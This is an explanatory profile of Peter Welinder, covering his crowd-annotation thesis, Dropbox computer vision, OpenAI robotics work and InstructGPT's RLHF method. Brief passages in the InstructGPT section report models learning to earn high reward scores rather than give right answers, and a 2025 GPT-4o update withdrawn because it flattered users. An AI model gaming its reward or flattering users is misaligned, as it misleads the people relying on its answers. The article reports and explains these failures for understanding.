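# Peter Welinder: from computer vision research at Caltech to product and devices at OpenAI

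## Caltech, Anchovi Labs and Dropbox, 2007 to 2017

Peter Welinder is a Swedish-born machine learning researcher and an executive at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He studied theoretical physics at Imperial College London from 2004 to 2007 and then did a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) from 2007 to 2012, according to the dates in The Org's staff directory profile, *Peter Welinder*. He co-founded Anchovi Labs, a photo software startup that the file storage company Dropbox bought in 2012, and then led machine learning at Dropbox. Around 2017 he joined OpenAI to work on robotics. He later ran product and partnerships there, then new products, and since 2025 he has worked on the hardware effort built on io, a startup co-founded by the designer Jony Ive.

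In machine learning, a program improves at a task by learning from data instead of following hand-written rules. Usually people supply examples with the right answer attached, such as photographs marked "bird" or "no bird", and the program learns to predict the answer for new ones. In reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

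### The thesis problem

Welinder began his doctorate in neuroscience. In *Peter Welinder*, a Weights & Biases podcast interview recorded while he worked in robotics, he recalled spending about half a year in a basement building devices to implant in rats' brains. Each device took about three months, and a mishap in surgery meant starting again. Robotics looked just as slow, since a student would spend most of a PhD getting the robot to work. He chose computer vision, the extraction of information from images, because robots and many other applications would need it.

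Welinder's thesis, *Hybrid Human-Machine Vision Systems* (2012), is about how to divide the work of annotating images, or recording what they show, among experts, crowds and software so that cost and error both stay low. Microscopes, satellites and phones were producing images far faster than anyone could annotate them. Experts annotate accurately but are expensive, while software costs almost nothing but in 2012 made too many mistakes to go unchecked. Crowdsourcing, which splits a job into small tasks for many people online, usually for small payments, falls between the two. Welinder used Amazon's crowdsourcing marketplace, Mechanical Turk. OpenAI would later depend on paid annotators too, to judge the answers of its language models.

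Welinder defended the thesis on 17 May 2012 before a committee chaired by his adviser, Pietro Perona. The thesis provides only parts of the system, the most basic of which is a way to judge annotators when nobody knows the right answers. Its last chapter lists combining crowds and classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) as work still to do.

### A model of the annotator

The common remedy for bad labels is to collect several per image and use the majority label. This gives every annotator an equal vote and works only if their mistakes are more or less independent. Chapter 3, joint work with Steve Branson, Serge Belongie and Perona, doesn't assume that annotators should count equally or that their mistakes are independent.

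In the chapter's model each image is a point *x*, whose coordinates stand for visual attributes such as beak shape or plumage colour. An annotator perceives a blurred version of that point, *x* plus random noise of spread σ. They weigh the coordinates in their own way, which the model records as a direction *w*, and answer "yes" if the weighted total reaches a personal threshold τ. The chance of a "yes" is therefore

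P(yes) = Φ((*w*·*x* − τ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1.

Competence corresponds to low noise, and bias is the threshold τ. Someone with a high τ says "bird" only when sure and so misses birds, while someone with a low τ raises false alarms. Expertise is the direction *w*, the features a person attends to. For example, an annotator who can tell ducks from geese may still mistake a grebe for a duck.

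With a single coordinate the arithmetic is simple. The model centres images that contain the bird on +1 and the others on −1, each group with a spread of 0.8, and measures an annotator's ability to tell them apart as

d′ = 2 / √(0.8² + σ²)

Noise of 0.6 gives a d′ of 2, which means an unbiased annotator mislabels about 15% of images. Without noise, d′ rises only to 2.5, and the annotator still mislabels roughly 11%, because the two groups of images overlap. The model therefore also accounts for photographs that are inherently hard to label.

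None of this requires ground truth, the correct labels against which people and programs are scored. To find the values that best explain the labels people gave, the fitting program adjusts its estimates of the annotators while holding its estimates of the images fixed, then does the reverse. It usually settles within 20 rounds. An annotator who reliably gives the opposite of the right answer gets a reversed *w*, so their wrong labels still count as evidence.

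In one experiment, 20 annotators classified each of 200 pictures of "greebles", computer-generated figures, into one of two classes. Welinder and his co-authors told some annotators to go by height and others by colour. The model identified both groups from the yes-or-no labels alone. It also identified a few people who had inverted their answers because of an ambiguously worded instruction.

A more realistic test used photographs of waterbirds. The team collected 50 images each of two duck species (mallards and American black ducks) and two other birds (Canada geese and red-necked grebes), plus 40 with no visible bird, and asked 40 annotators per image whether they could see a duck. The annotators fell into roughly three groups: those who picked out only ducks, those who also accepted grebes, and those who accepted both grebes and geese. The annotator model got 75.4% of the images right,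 compared with 68.3% for majority voting and 60.4% for GLAD, an earlier method that accounts for image difficulty and annotator skill but not annotator bias.

The model labeled 17 more of the 240 photographs correctly than majority voting did. That is a real improvement, but one image in four was still labeled wrong after 40 people had looked at it, and a program that always answered "no duck" would have scored 58%. Adding more voters does little to correct a mistake that many of them share. The model can separate the groups of voters, but without outside information it has trouble identifying which group is right about what a duck is.

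Birds suited this research because amateurs confuse them in systematic ways. Welinder also helped build CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. Its makers searched the photo site Flickr for each species name and, since many results showed something else, had annotators answer a yes-or-no question about each picture. They also collected yes-or-no labels for visual attributes. A version with about twice as many images, CUB-200-2011, came out the following year. Researchers have used both sets mainly to test whether programs can tell very similar categories apart.

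Chapters 4 to 6 extend the approach to other kinds of label. A scale of three to five confidence levels carries more information than a yes or no. In one study, annotators grouped images by similarity, and their groupings yielded categories that nobody had specified beforehand. Welinder says his main part in that study was the experiments. In another study, annotators marked cell nuclei in microscope images. Counting a nucleus whenever two of ten annotators had marked it gave totals that followed one pathologist's counts almost as closely as a second pathologist's did (R² of 0.87 against 0.91). The totals were about four cells too high per image. Paying 20 cents an image instead of 3 made no significant difference to the time people spent.

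### Choosing whom to ask next

Collecting forty labels per image is impractical for millions of images. Chapter 7 therefore uses a simpler model of the annotator, based only on the probability of answering correctly when the bird is present and when it is absent. It then examines how few labels are enough.

The rule is Bayesian. Start with the prior odds that the photograph shows the bird. For each label, multiply by how much more probable that label would be if the bird were there than if it were not. Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time says "bird", and two who are right 60% of the time say "no bird". The first label multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each of the others multiplies them by 0.4/0.6. From even prior odds the result is

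9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4

or 4 to 1 for "bird", although the majority said no.

The program then checks whether odds of 4 to 1 are high enough. In his experiments, Welinder set the threshold at 2 on a logarithmic scale, which in base 10 means odds of 100 to 1, so the program would request another label for this photograph. If a second 90% annotator also said "bird", the odds would rise to 36 to 1. A third would raise them to 324 to 1, and the program would stop requesting labels. Easy pictures need two or three labels from good annotators, while hard ones get more, up to a limit of 15.

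The program estimates each annotator's accuracy from their work and updates the estimates after every batch of 20 new images. Once it has enough evidence about someone, it puts them on a list of experts if their error rate is below about 15%, or on a list of people to exclude if it isn't. New images go to the experts first and, if none responds in time, to anyone not excluded. The exclusions matter because careless workers can get through many images. When 85 people drew boxes around birds, only two completed all 911 photographs, and their work was consistently worse than the rest.

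Welinder tested the method on 1,514 photographs that might show a black-chinned hummingbird, labeled by 47 workers, and 2,401 that might show a reddish egret, labeled by 54. Each photograph already had 15 labels, which he replayed as if the program were requesting them one at a time. On the hummingbirds, the program's error rate was almost three times lower than that of the same model when it used a fixed number of labels per image and did not choose annotators. On the egrets, the fixed scheme needed twice as many labels to do as well. The error rate on the hummingbirds was 0.75% when he excluded the 8% of photographs that remained doubtful even with all 15 labels.

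However, no ornithologist checked these answers. The comparison treated the model's own answer from all 15 labels as correct, so the error rates measure how often the program reached that same answer with fewer labels. The 15-label answer could itself be wrong, and the waterbird results make this a real concern. The saving in labels is well supported, but the accuracy of the final answers is much less so.

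### Testing a classifier with ten labels

Chapter 8 moves from crowd workers to automated classifiers. Welinder's example is a biologist who downloads a program for classifying the behaviour of fruit flies. Another laboratory trained it under its own lighting, so the published accuracy may not hold in her laboratory. Checking every output by hand would defeat the program's purpose.

Most classifiers give each item a score and label as positive everything above some cut-off. The method assumes that the scores form two overlapping humps, one for true positives and one for true negatives, each with a standard mathematical shape. If a share π of the items is positive, an unlabelled item with score *s* has probability density

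(1 − π) *p*₀(*s*) + π *p*₁(*s*)

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ describe the negative and positive humps. For an item that an expert has labelled, only the matching term applies. A thousand or more unlabelled scores do much of the work of fixing the curves, and a few expert labels help to pin down which items belong where. From the fitted curves it is easy to calculate recall, the share of true positives that the classifier finds, and precision, the share of its positives that are correct, together with a margin of uncertainty for each.

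For one pedestrian detector, run on a public set of photographs, 10 labels were enough to closely reproduce the precision and recall found by labelling everything. More labels only narrowed the margins of error. The thesis's claim that 10 labels can suffice comes from this favourable case. In another pedestrian collection, real pedestrians made up between 0.1% and 6% of the detections. Labels for randomly picked items were therefore nearly all negative and showed little about how the scores of real pedestrians were distributed, so Welinder had the program select the items whose labels would most reduce its uncertainty. His plotted results for that collection use 50 labels.

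The method depends on choosing curves that match the shape of the humps. Welinder fitted standard curves to 78 sets of scores, and either the truncated normal or the gamma was always among the three best. In at least one case, a classifier of handwritten digits, he noted that a more complicated curve would have fitted better. Someone with only ten labels has little means of noticing that. Still, the method showed the user how uncertain the estimate was, which a published accuracy figure from another laboratory could not do. He published a version of the work with Perona and Max Welling in 2013 as *A Lazy Man's Approach to Benchmarking*, according to ML Anthology's *Welinder, Peter*.

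### Anchovi Labs

The thesis was in effect a plan for a service, and the Caltech group tried to sell it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs a programme called I-Corps, which puts academic teams through a course in entrepreneurship to find out whether anyone would pay for their research. Caltech's *Innovation in Image Annotation* announced that the programme had selected Perona "and colleagues including graduate student, Peter Welinder". The project's final report, which the grants database Grantome reproduces, instead lists Perona, an industrial mentor named E. di Bernardo, and, as technical lead, Boris Babenko, a computer vision researcher from the University of California, San Diego. Welinder was evidently part of the proposal, but it is less clear how much he had to do with the course.

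The team, called Anchovi, first planned to let scientists and companies train a system to annotate their own images, for example by finding the cancerous cells on a slide or counting the cars in a satellite picture of a car park. It built a prototype and interviewed about 60 possible customers. None was an "earlyvangelist", a term used by Steve Blank, who taught the course, for a customer keen enough to buy an unfinished product. So the team switched to helping ordinary people store, search and sort their phone pictures, and about 60 more interviews went much better. It considered reaching users directly on the web or through apps for storage companies such as Amazon and Dropbox. A meeting with Dropbox ended in an offer to merge the two efforts.

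The scientific plan also received public funding. In August 2012, Wilson reported in *Image annotation combines machine vision and crowd-sourcing* that Babenko had won an NSF small-business award for a system combining crowds and machine vision, and that "Babenko and his colleagues" had founded Anchovi Labs to serve science and industry. The Grantome abstract for NSF grant 1214590 describes the project in nearly the same words but names no recipient, so it is very probably the same award, though this is not confirmed.

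The sources on Anchovi Labs' founders are broadly consistent. The Org lists Welinder as co-founder and chief executive. In *Boris Babenko, PhD*, Babenko writes that he started the company after his doctorate and then moved to Dropbox as an engineer. Welinder also mentions one co-founder who joined Dropbox with him. Perona's laboratory supplied much of the technology, and *Anchovi Labs Completes Sale to Dropbox*, a notice from the startup's law firm, Stradling, calls the company a Caltech spin-out.

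The I-Corps report dates the sale to October 2012, while *Welinder Peter*, an entry in the financial directory Zonebourse, gives 20 September. By then the product was software for organising, browsing and sharing personal photographs, according to Fenwick, the law firm that acted for Dropbox. The parties did not disclose the price.

### Dropbox

Welinder told Weights & Biases that about half the files on Dropbox in 2012 were images, many billions of them, and that the company had no idea what they showed. His and his co-founder's job was to make the images useful. Much of the early work was simple indexing, so that people could sort or search their pictures by date and place. As more businesses adopted Dropbox, many users turned out to be photographing documents instead of scanning them, then losing the photographs among their other pictures. His team built a feature to find those photographs,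 and later one to read the text in them.

Patents give the firmest evidence of his own part. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* credits him with 26, on subjects that include cropping images, scoring photographs from an event and tracking shared links. The total somewhat overstates his output, since nine of the patents share two titles, both about photographed documents. *Scanbox* (Chajed, Welinder and colleagues, 2015), an early patent that Dropbox filed in September 2013, describes a way to classify an image from a compact summary of its pixels. Docoh's *822 patents* lists Welinder as the first-named inventor on a patent for finding the edges of a document in a live camera picture.

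In *Fast and Accurate Document Detection for Scanning* (2016), Ying Xiong, one of Welinder's co-inventors on that patent, explained how Dropbox's phone scanner does this. The program marks strong edges, finds the straight lines that pass through the most edge points, and treats the places where those lines cross as possible corners. It then scores every four-sided figure those corners can form and keeps the best. The team avoided a deep neural network (a program with many layers that learns features from data) because one would have been too slow and needed too much memory for a phone. Users were 60% less likely to correct the result by hand than with Apple's rectangle detector. Xiong's article does not mention Welinder, so his link to the method comes from the patent.

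For reading the text, however, deep learning worked better. *Creating a Modern OCR Pipeline Using Computer Vision and Deep Learning* (Neuberg, 2017) credits this work to the team as a whole. The team trained a network on about a million artificial images of words, and it read 79% of test words correctly. More realistic fonts, shadows and creases raised accuracy to the high 80s, and adding 20,000 real word images raised it to the mid-90s. On whole documents, the first complete system was only about 44% accurate, mainly because it split and merged words or read noise as text. The team had to add confidence scores and a dictionary before the system matched the best existing products.

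Labels were again a bottleneck, and privacy was now a concern too. Some users had donated real documents, which Dropbox would not show to anonymous crowd workers. The team built its own annotation platform, DropTurk, which sent public data to Mechanical Turk and private data to a few contractors under non-disclosure agreements. It also tracked how well each worker performed. The platform clearly resembles the work in Welinder's thesis, though Neuberg does not trace it to him.

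Welinder recalls that the team beat the public benchmarks for text recognition in three months and then needed about a year to ship the feature. He dated this to around 2014, but he also remembered the software library TensorFlow arriving before the work was finished. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, so some of the work must have come later than 2014. Much of the extra year went into reducing costs, because a fraction of a cent per photograph becomes a large sum over billions of photographs. One or two engineers spent months trimming the network, trying five layers instead of six. According to OpenAI's *Team update*, by the time he left he had led Dropbox's photo infrastructure, computer vision and machine learning teams.

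## Robotics research at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020

Welinder had passed over robotics as a student but returned to it at OpenAI. He was working there by July 2017, when he and nine colleagues published *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). In the Weights & Biases interview, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Robotics* (Gradient Dissent), he says he knew people at OpenAI who were just starting a robotics team, which makes him one of its early members.

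He joined because deep learning seemed to have turned robot perception into a matter of getting enough data. Control, the choice of how to move each joint, was still hard, but programs had begun to learn computer games by reinforcement learning, and he thought robots might learn to move the same way. The team wanted general-purpose robots that could cope with a home as well as a factory. By his account, it had no clear idea how to build them beyond pushing simple learning methods very far.

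*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) lists each team member's contributions. It names Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, as the team's leader and Welinder as one of six people who led parts of the project and set research directions. The podcast's host slightly overstates Welinder's role by introducing him as "robotics lead". Welinder also worked on the robot platform's software and on the system that located the cube from camera images, which was close to his earlier field, computer vision.

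### Learning from failed attempts

The team's first robot was a Fetch, a mobile machine with one arm and a two-fingered gripper. They screwed it to the floor. Suppose the robot has to push a block to a mark 20 cm to the right. The simplest reward is −1 for every moment the block is off the mark and 0 once it is there. An untrained arm moves mostly at random and almost never gets the block to the mark, so nearly every attempt gets the same score and gives the program nothing to learn from.

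Hindsight experience replay gets around this by changing the goal afterwards. If the arm knocks the block 10 cm to the left, the program stores the attempt as it happened, with a reward of −1 at every step. It then stores a second copy with the goal changed to where the block ended up, so the last step earns 0. The second copy is valid because the goal affects what the arm tries to do but not how the block slides. The network takes the goal as an input, so practice at hitting accidental targets gradually carries over to the intended one.

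Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem, in which a program flips switches one at a time until they match a random pattern. A standard algorithm solved the problem with up to 13 switches, but with hindsight replay it could solve it with 50, which have about a quadrillion possible patterns.

They then gave a simulated Fetch arm three tasks: pushing a box, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The standard algorithm failed at all three, but with hindsight replay it did them almost perfectly. The best version replayed each moment with several goals taken from later in the same attempt, instead of only the final position. The criteria for success were loose, though. A box 5 cm wide counted as delivered if it ended within 7 cm of the target, and the puck had a margin of 20 cm.

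Engineers often deal with rare rewards by giving partial credit, such as for moving a box closer to its target. The simple versions the team tried failed on every task, with or without hindsight replay. Sometimes the arm learned to leave the box alone, because a clumsy push earned less reward than doing nothing.

On a real Fetch robot, the lifting program succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. It had trained in simulation with exact box positions, but the real robot got the position from a camera, which was slightly off. The team retrained the program with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, and it then succeeded in 5 of 5 trials. Five trials are very few, but the fix was an early, small example of the method the team's later work depended on.

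### From simulation to a robot hand

Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of attempts, and a real robot would break long before completing them. A simulator does not wear out, but it never matches the real robot exactly, and a program trained in it can come to rely on the differences. Domain randomization is a way to prevent this. The program trains in many versions of the simulation, with different friction, weights, delays, lighting and colours, and has to find behaviour that works in all of them, which should then also work on the real robot.

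Randomization greatly improved how well the vision system that Welinder helped build worked on real images. The system learned only from images made with rendering software that he and two colleagues had written. Without randomization, its estimates of the cube's orientation were off by about 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones, which is no better than random guessing. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°. The technique is still in use. *Dex-One2Many* (2026), a paper on teaching robot hands from a single human demonstration, varies the simulated hand's stiffness between 0.8 and 1.25 times its original value.

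Welinder told Gradient Dissent that the team chose a hand after going to a robotics conference and asking people what would impress them. Each person named their own problem first, but two difficulties kept coming up: robots with many joints, and tasks that involve touching and moving objects. A human-like hand has both, so the team bought the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has 20 motor-driven joints, and looked for the most complicated thing to put in it.

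The first result, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), used a plain block with coloured faces. The hand had to turn the block to a given orientation, within about 23°, then to another, until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 in a row. The real hand managed 18.8 turns on average, with a median of 13, compared with an average of 43.4 in simulation. Welinder and his co-authors credited the hand's dexterity to extensive randomization, large-scale computing, a network with memory, and sensors that a simulator could imitate.

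To get that result, the team had spent months choosing by hand how much to vary each property, going back and forth between simulator and robot. When they ran the same network again in 2019, after changes to the hand and its surroundings, the average fell to 4.

Hardware problems took up much of the team's time. An untrained program drives the motors at full speed in all directions, and Welinder recalls fingers hanging loose within an hour. The hand's makers, who usually ran it for five minutes at a time, watched in horror. Each repair could take a month. The team had the cube task working in simulation within two or three weeks and expected to need another month or so for the real hand, but that took about two years. Welinder says he isn't sure, in hindsight, how smart it was to start with such a hard problem.

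### The Rubik's Cube

A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, computed the moves needed to solve the puzzle, and the neural network only controlled the fingers that carried them out. Each step was either a 90-degree turn of the top face or a flip of the whole cube to bring another face to the top. About 12 times a second, the network received the positions of the fingertips and the cube, along with the angles of the cube's faces, and output a small movement for each of the 20 joints.

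The training method had also changed. Hindsight replay requires an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal, and the algorithm used to train the hand could not. The team went back to giving partial credit, with a reward for progress towards each step, 5 points for completing it and a penalty of 20 points for dropping the cube.

The main novelty was automatic domain randomization, which removed the need to set the variations by hand. Each property of the simulation has a range, which at first is a single value based on measurements of the real robot. The program repeatedly sets one property to the edge of its range and records how many steps the network completes. Once it has enough results, it compares their average *p* with two thresholds. For the upper edge φ of a range, the rule is

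φ → φ + Δ if *p* ≥ *t*(high), φ → φ − Δ if *p* ≤ *t*(low)

where Δ is a fixed step. The simulation therefore gets harder only as fast as the network improves. By the end of training the simulated cube could be anything from 49 to 66 mm wide, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², against 9.8 on Earth.

In the block task, two networks given the same amount of training performed almost equally in simulation, but on the real hand the one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 turns and the one with hand-set ranges averaged 2.7. The longest-trained network averaged 32 turns.

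Training for the cube ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and simulated about 13,000 years of experience. Akkaya and colleagues then gave each network ten trials on the real hand, using the same scramble each time. The hand started with a solved cube and worked towards the scrambled state, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled cube but easier to set up. The full sequence took 43 steps, including 26 face turns. Half of it, 22 steps, corresponds to a cube that needs 15 face turns.

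| Training | Source of face angles | Mean steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest variation | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
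| Same network as the row above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The headline figures of 60% and 20% thus represent six and two successes out of ten. Two in ten is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. The full scramble was a harsh test, however, because it required 26 quarter turns, the most that any cube can need, and nearly all cubes need fewer.

The team also studied why such varied training carries over to a real hand. They proposed that no network could memorize a separate solution for every simulated world, so theirs had to learn to identify which world it was in from the first few movements. The evidence for this is fairly good. In 10,000 simulated trials, flips took about 4 seconds once the network had adapted, 1.6 seconds less than the first flip, and they slowed down again when the team wiped the network's memory. A second, small program used the contents of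 that memory to predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, and was right more than 80% of the time. The real hand also kept working with a rubber glove on, with some fingers tied together and while someone poked it with a toy giraffe, but the team did not measure how well it performed under these conditions.

### The dispute over "solving"

Within days of the announcement in October 2019, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused OpenAI of misleading the public. Wiltz (2019) reports in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* that Marcus objected that the hand followed a ready-made solving algorithm, that it succeeded only 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, that the cube contained sensors, and that the skill had not been extended to other objects. He called the work impressive but suggested that "manipulating" was more accurate than "solving".

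OpenAI's Zaremba acknowledged that results were weaker without the sensors, and blamed the vision system, which he thought could improve. When Marcus wrote that the success rate on a full scramble without sensors was zero, Zaremba answered "Not true Gary", although his own team had published a result of zero out of ten. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called the criticism "bad faith", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed*. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but called the press releases "weapons-grade".

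OpenAI disclosed the solver's name in the paper, explained there that the problem was sensing and control, and gave both success rates in the blog post. But Marcus was right about the effect on non-experts. The Washington Post said in its headline that the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its own". Even Wiltz, who defended OpenAI, wrongly wrote that it had taught an AI the rules and methods of solving a cube. Marcus's complaint about other objects also holds, since the team trained each network for a single task.

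Welinder had started out thinking that deep reinforcement learning might work for robots, and after the cube result he told Gradient Dissent "this is totally the path". He argued that enough computing power can solve any problem that can be simulated, a hypothesis he admitted was somewhat controversial. He also argued that many useful tasks should be easier than a Rubik's Cube. The experiment only partly supports his view, because OpenAI solved the cube in simulation in weeks but took two years to transfer the solution to one real hand, fixed in place, with one object.

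### Why OpenAI closed the team

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, but this became public only the following year. In *What could make AI conscious?*, an episode of Gradient Dissent released on 3 June 2021, Zaremba said that he had disbanded the team himself. A spokesperson confirmed the date in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. The spokesperson explained that other approaches led to faster progress, and named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's judgements of a model's outputs.

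Zaremba himself blamed a lack of data. The team had expected to get very far with data that its programs generated in simulation. Meanwhile, OpenAI's language models were learning from existing text, and this "pre-training" enabled them to do many tasks straight away. Zaremba estimated that it made a model's "IQ points" 100 times cheaper. Robotics had no equivalent, and 13,000 simulated years with a cube taught the network only about that cube. He thought powerful video models might eventually provide one, but they needed far more computing power than text models and would have to run fast enough to control a robot.

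He still believed in the team's approach, and said OpenAI would probably have continued if it had been a robotics company. But its aim was artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn any task a person can. VentureBeat suggested that money was also a reason, because robotics is expensive and OpenAI had begun to sell access to its language models. That is plausible, but neither Zaremba nor the spokesperson said so.

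Wodecki (2024) reported in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* that OpenAI was recruiting for robotics again by June 2024. In October 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a humanoid robot the company was building, according to Parvez (2026) in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*. A month later, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company had moved its robotics researchers to other teams, as its general-purpose models were starting to run robots.

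## The API, InstructGPT and public positions, 2020 to 2024

Welinder had begun moving into product work before the robotics team closed. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced its first commercial product, an API, or interface that lets outside developers use OpenAI's models in their own products. He signed the announcement with OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and executive Mira Murati. The API ran language models from the GPT-3 family, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

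*Fireside Chat with Peter Welinder* (Karayev, 2023) summarises Welinder's account of how the API came about. OpenAI had a model that could do many things, but the team could not decide which of them to sell. They considered a translation system, a writing assistant and a chatbot, then chose to sell access to the model and let other companies work out the products. After improving the API's performance, they demonstrated it to hundreds of companies and found ten launch partners.

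By November 2021 Welinder was vice president of products and partnerships. The Org describes the job as overseeing OpenAI's product and commercialization efforts. The job also made him one of the people who publicly explained who could use the models and on what terms.

### Who could use GPT-3

The API took in text and returned text. A developer could "program" it by writing a few examples of a task, and the model would continue the pattern. OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models. Sales would help pay for research, and small companies could not afford to run such large models themselves. OpenAI also could not predict what people would do with something so general, and through an API it could cut off customers who misused a model, which it could not do once people had downloaded it.

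Developers had to apply and be approved to join a private test. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). Before a product built on GPT-3 could go live, OpenAI also reviewed who would use it, how risky it was and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. The risk depended largely on how open-ended the product was. A tool that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt was riskier than one that drafted short replies for an employee to check. OpenAI said it would end access for harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

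OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), Welinder said the company had added safety features and that more developers would find more problems worth solving. He also thought wider access would help with "solving AI safety in practice", because OpenAI could start while the stakes were low and build up its tools and capacity to respond.

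Welinder told Axios that the rate of misuse so far had "been really, really low". This was weaker evidence than it sounds because it covered only the misuse OpenAI had noticed among developers it had already screened, and the company was about to let people experiment without screening them first.

However, the second check stayed in place, so developers still needed approval to launch at scale. OpenAI (2021) also offered a free content filter and published a list of banned content, which included malware, material for political campaigns and most adult content. It banned adult content because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones, and said it planned to relax some of these bans as the filters improved.

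### InstructGPT

One of the improvements OpenAI cited that November was a series of models that followed instructions better. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages rather than to do what a user asks. According to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old with similar requests about the theory of gravity and the Big Bang, as if completing a list. The new model, InstructGPT, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

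*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains the method. Welinder is one of its 20 authors but not one of the nine marked as primary. The paper describes the work as a project of OpenAI's alignment team, which studied how to make models do what people intend. The team used an existing technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on requests that customers had typed into the API's test page. The annotators were about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test.

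Training had three steps. Annotators first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. In the second step, the model produced four to nine answers to each prompt, and an annotator ranked them from best to worst. This was an efficient way to collect judgements, because a ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs.

From these comparisons the team trained a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The training assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

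P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices.

In the last step, the reward model took the annotators' place. The language model answered about 31,000 new prompts, and reinforcement learning shifted it towards answers with higher scores. The quantity it tried to maximise for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* was

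*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

where π is the probability that the model now gives to that answer, π₀ is the probability before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term discourages the model from drifting far from where it started. Without it, the model could find odd answers that the reward model overrates, since the reward model only approximates what people like.

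Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. They still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples before each request. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have contained only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

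The gains in safety were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but no less without that instruction, and far more when instructed to produce toxic text. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought its tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation.

The preference results also depend on who was asked. A second group of annotators, who had supplied no training data, liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people. But annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and to save money the team usually had only one annotator judge each comparison. With one judgement per item, nobody can tell a careless annotator from one with different values, a problem Welinder's thesis had addressed. The prompts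 also came from a narrow group of users. Over 96% were in English, and OpenAI had started its waiting list with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks.

InstructGPT became the API's default in January 2022, after more than a year of testing with customers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that the company made the change because InstructGPT followed instructions much better than GPT-3, made up fewer facts and was slightly less toxic. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Early versions did worse than GPT-3 on some academic tests, which could have put customers off, but mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last training step removed most of the gap.

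In 2026 the central weakness of RLHF is still that a model learns to earn a high score, which does not always make its answers right or useful. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users. Two of the company's leaders discussed this episode and RLHF in *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025).

### Learning by release

OpenAI releases models in steps and uses what happens to correct them, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Welinder's remark to Axios about starting with low stakes was an early statement of this policy. He defended it at more length in June 2023 in *Open AI VP of Product Peter Welinder on OpenAI's Strategy*, an episode of Unsupervised Learning, a podcast from the venture capital firm Redpoint. The fullest written account of that conversation is an automatic summary by TubeGraph, which is more reliable for his arguments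 than for his exact words.

Welinder divided the risks of AI into two groups. One was misinformation, deepfakes and bias, which he thought people could overcome. He argued that false stories do little damage until they spread, and that the social networks and email services that spread them already have defences. He thought no model could be entirely free of bias, so he wanted users to be able to set a model's leanings within limits.

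Welinder thought superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, could threaten humanity's existence and that surprisingly few people were working on the problem. He wanted more research on what happens inside neural networks, a more exact definition of alignment, and tests of whether one model can supervise another. He also thought governments should know when superintelligence was getting close, partly by tracking how much computing power companies used for training.

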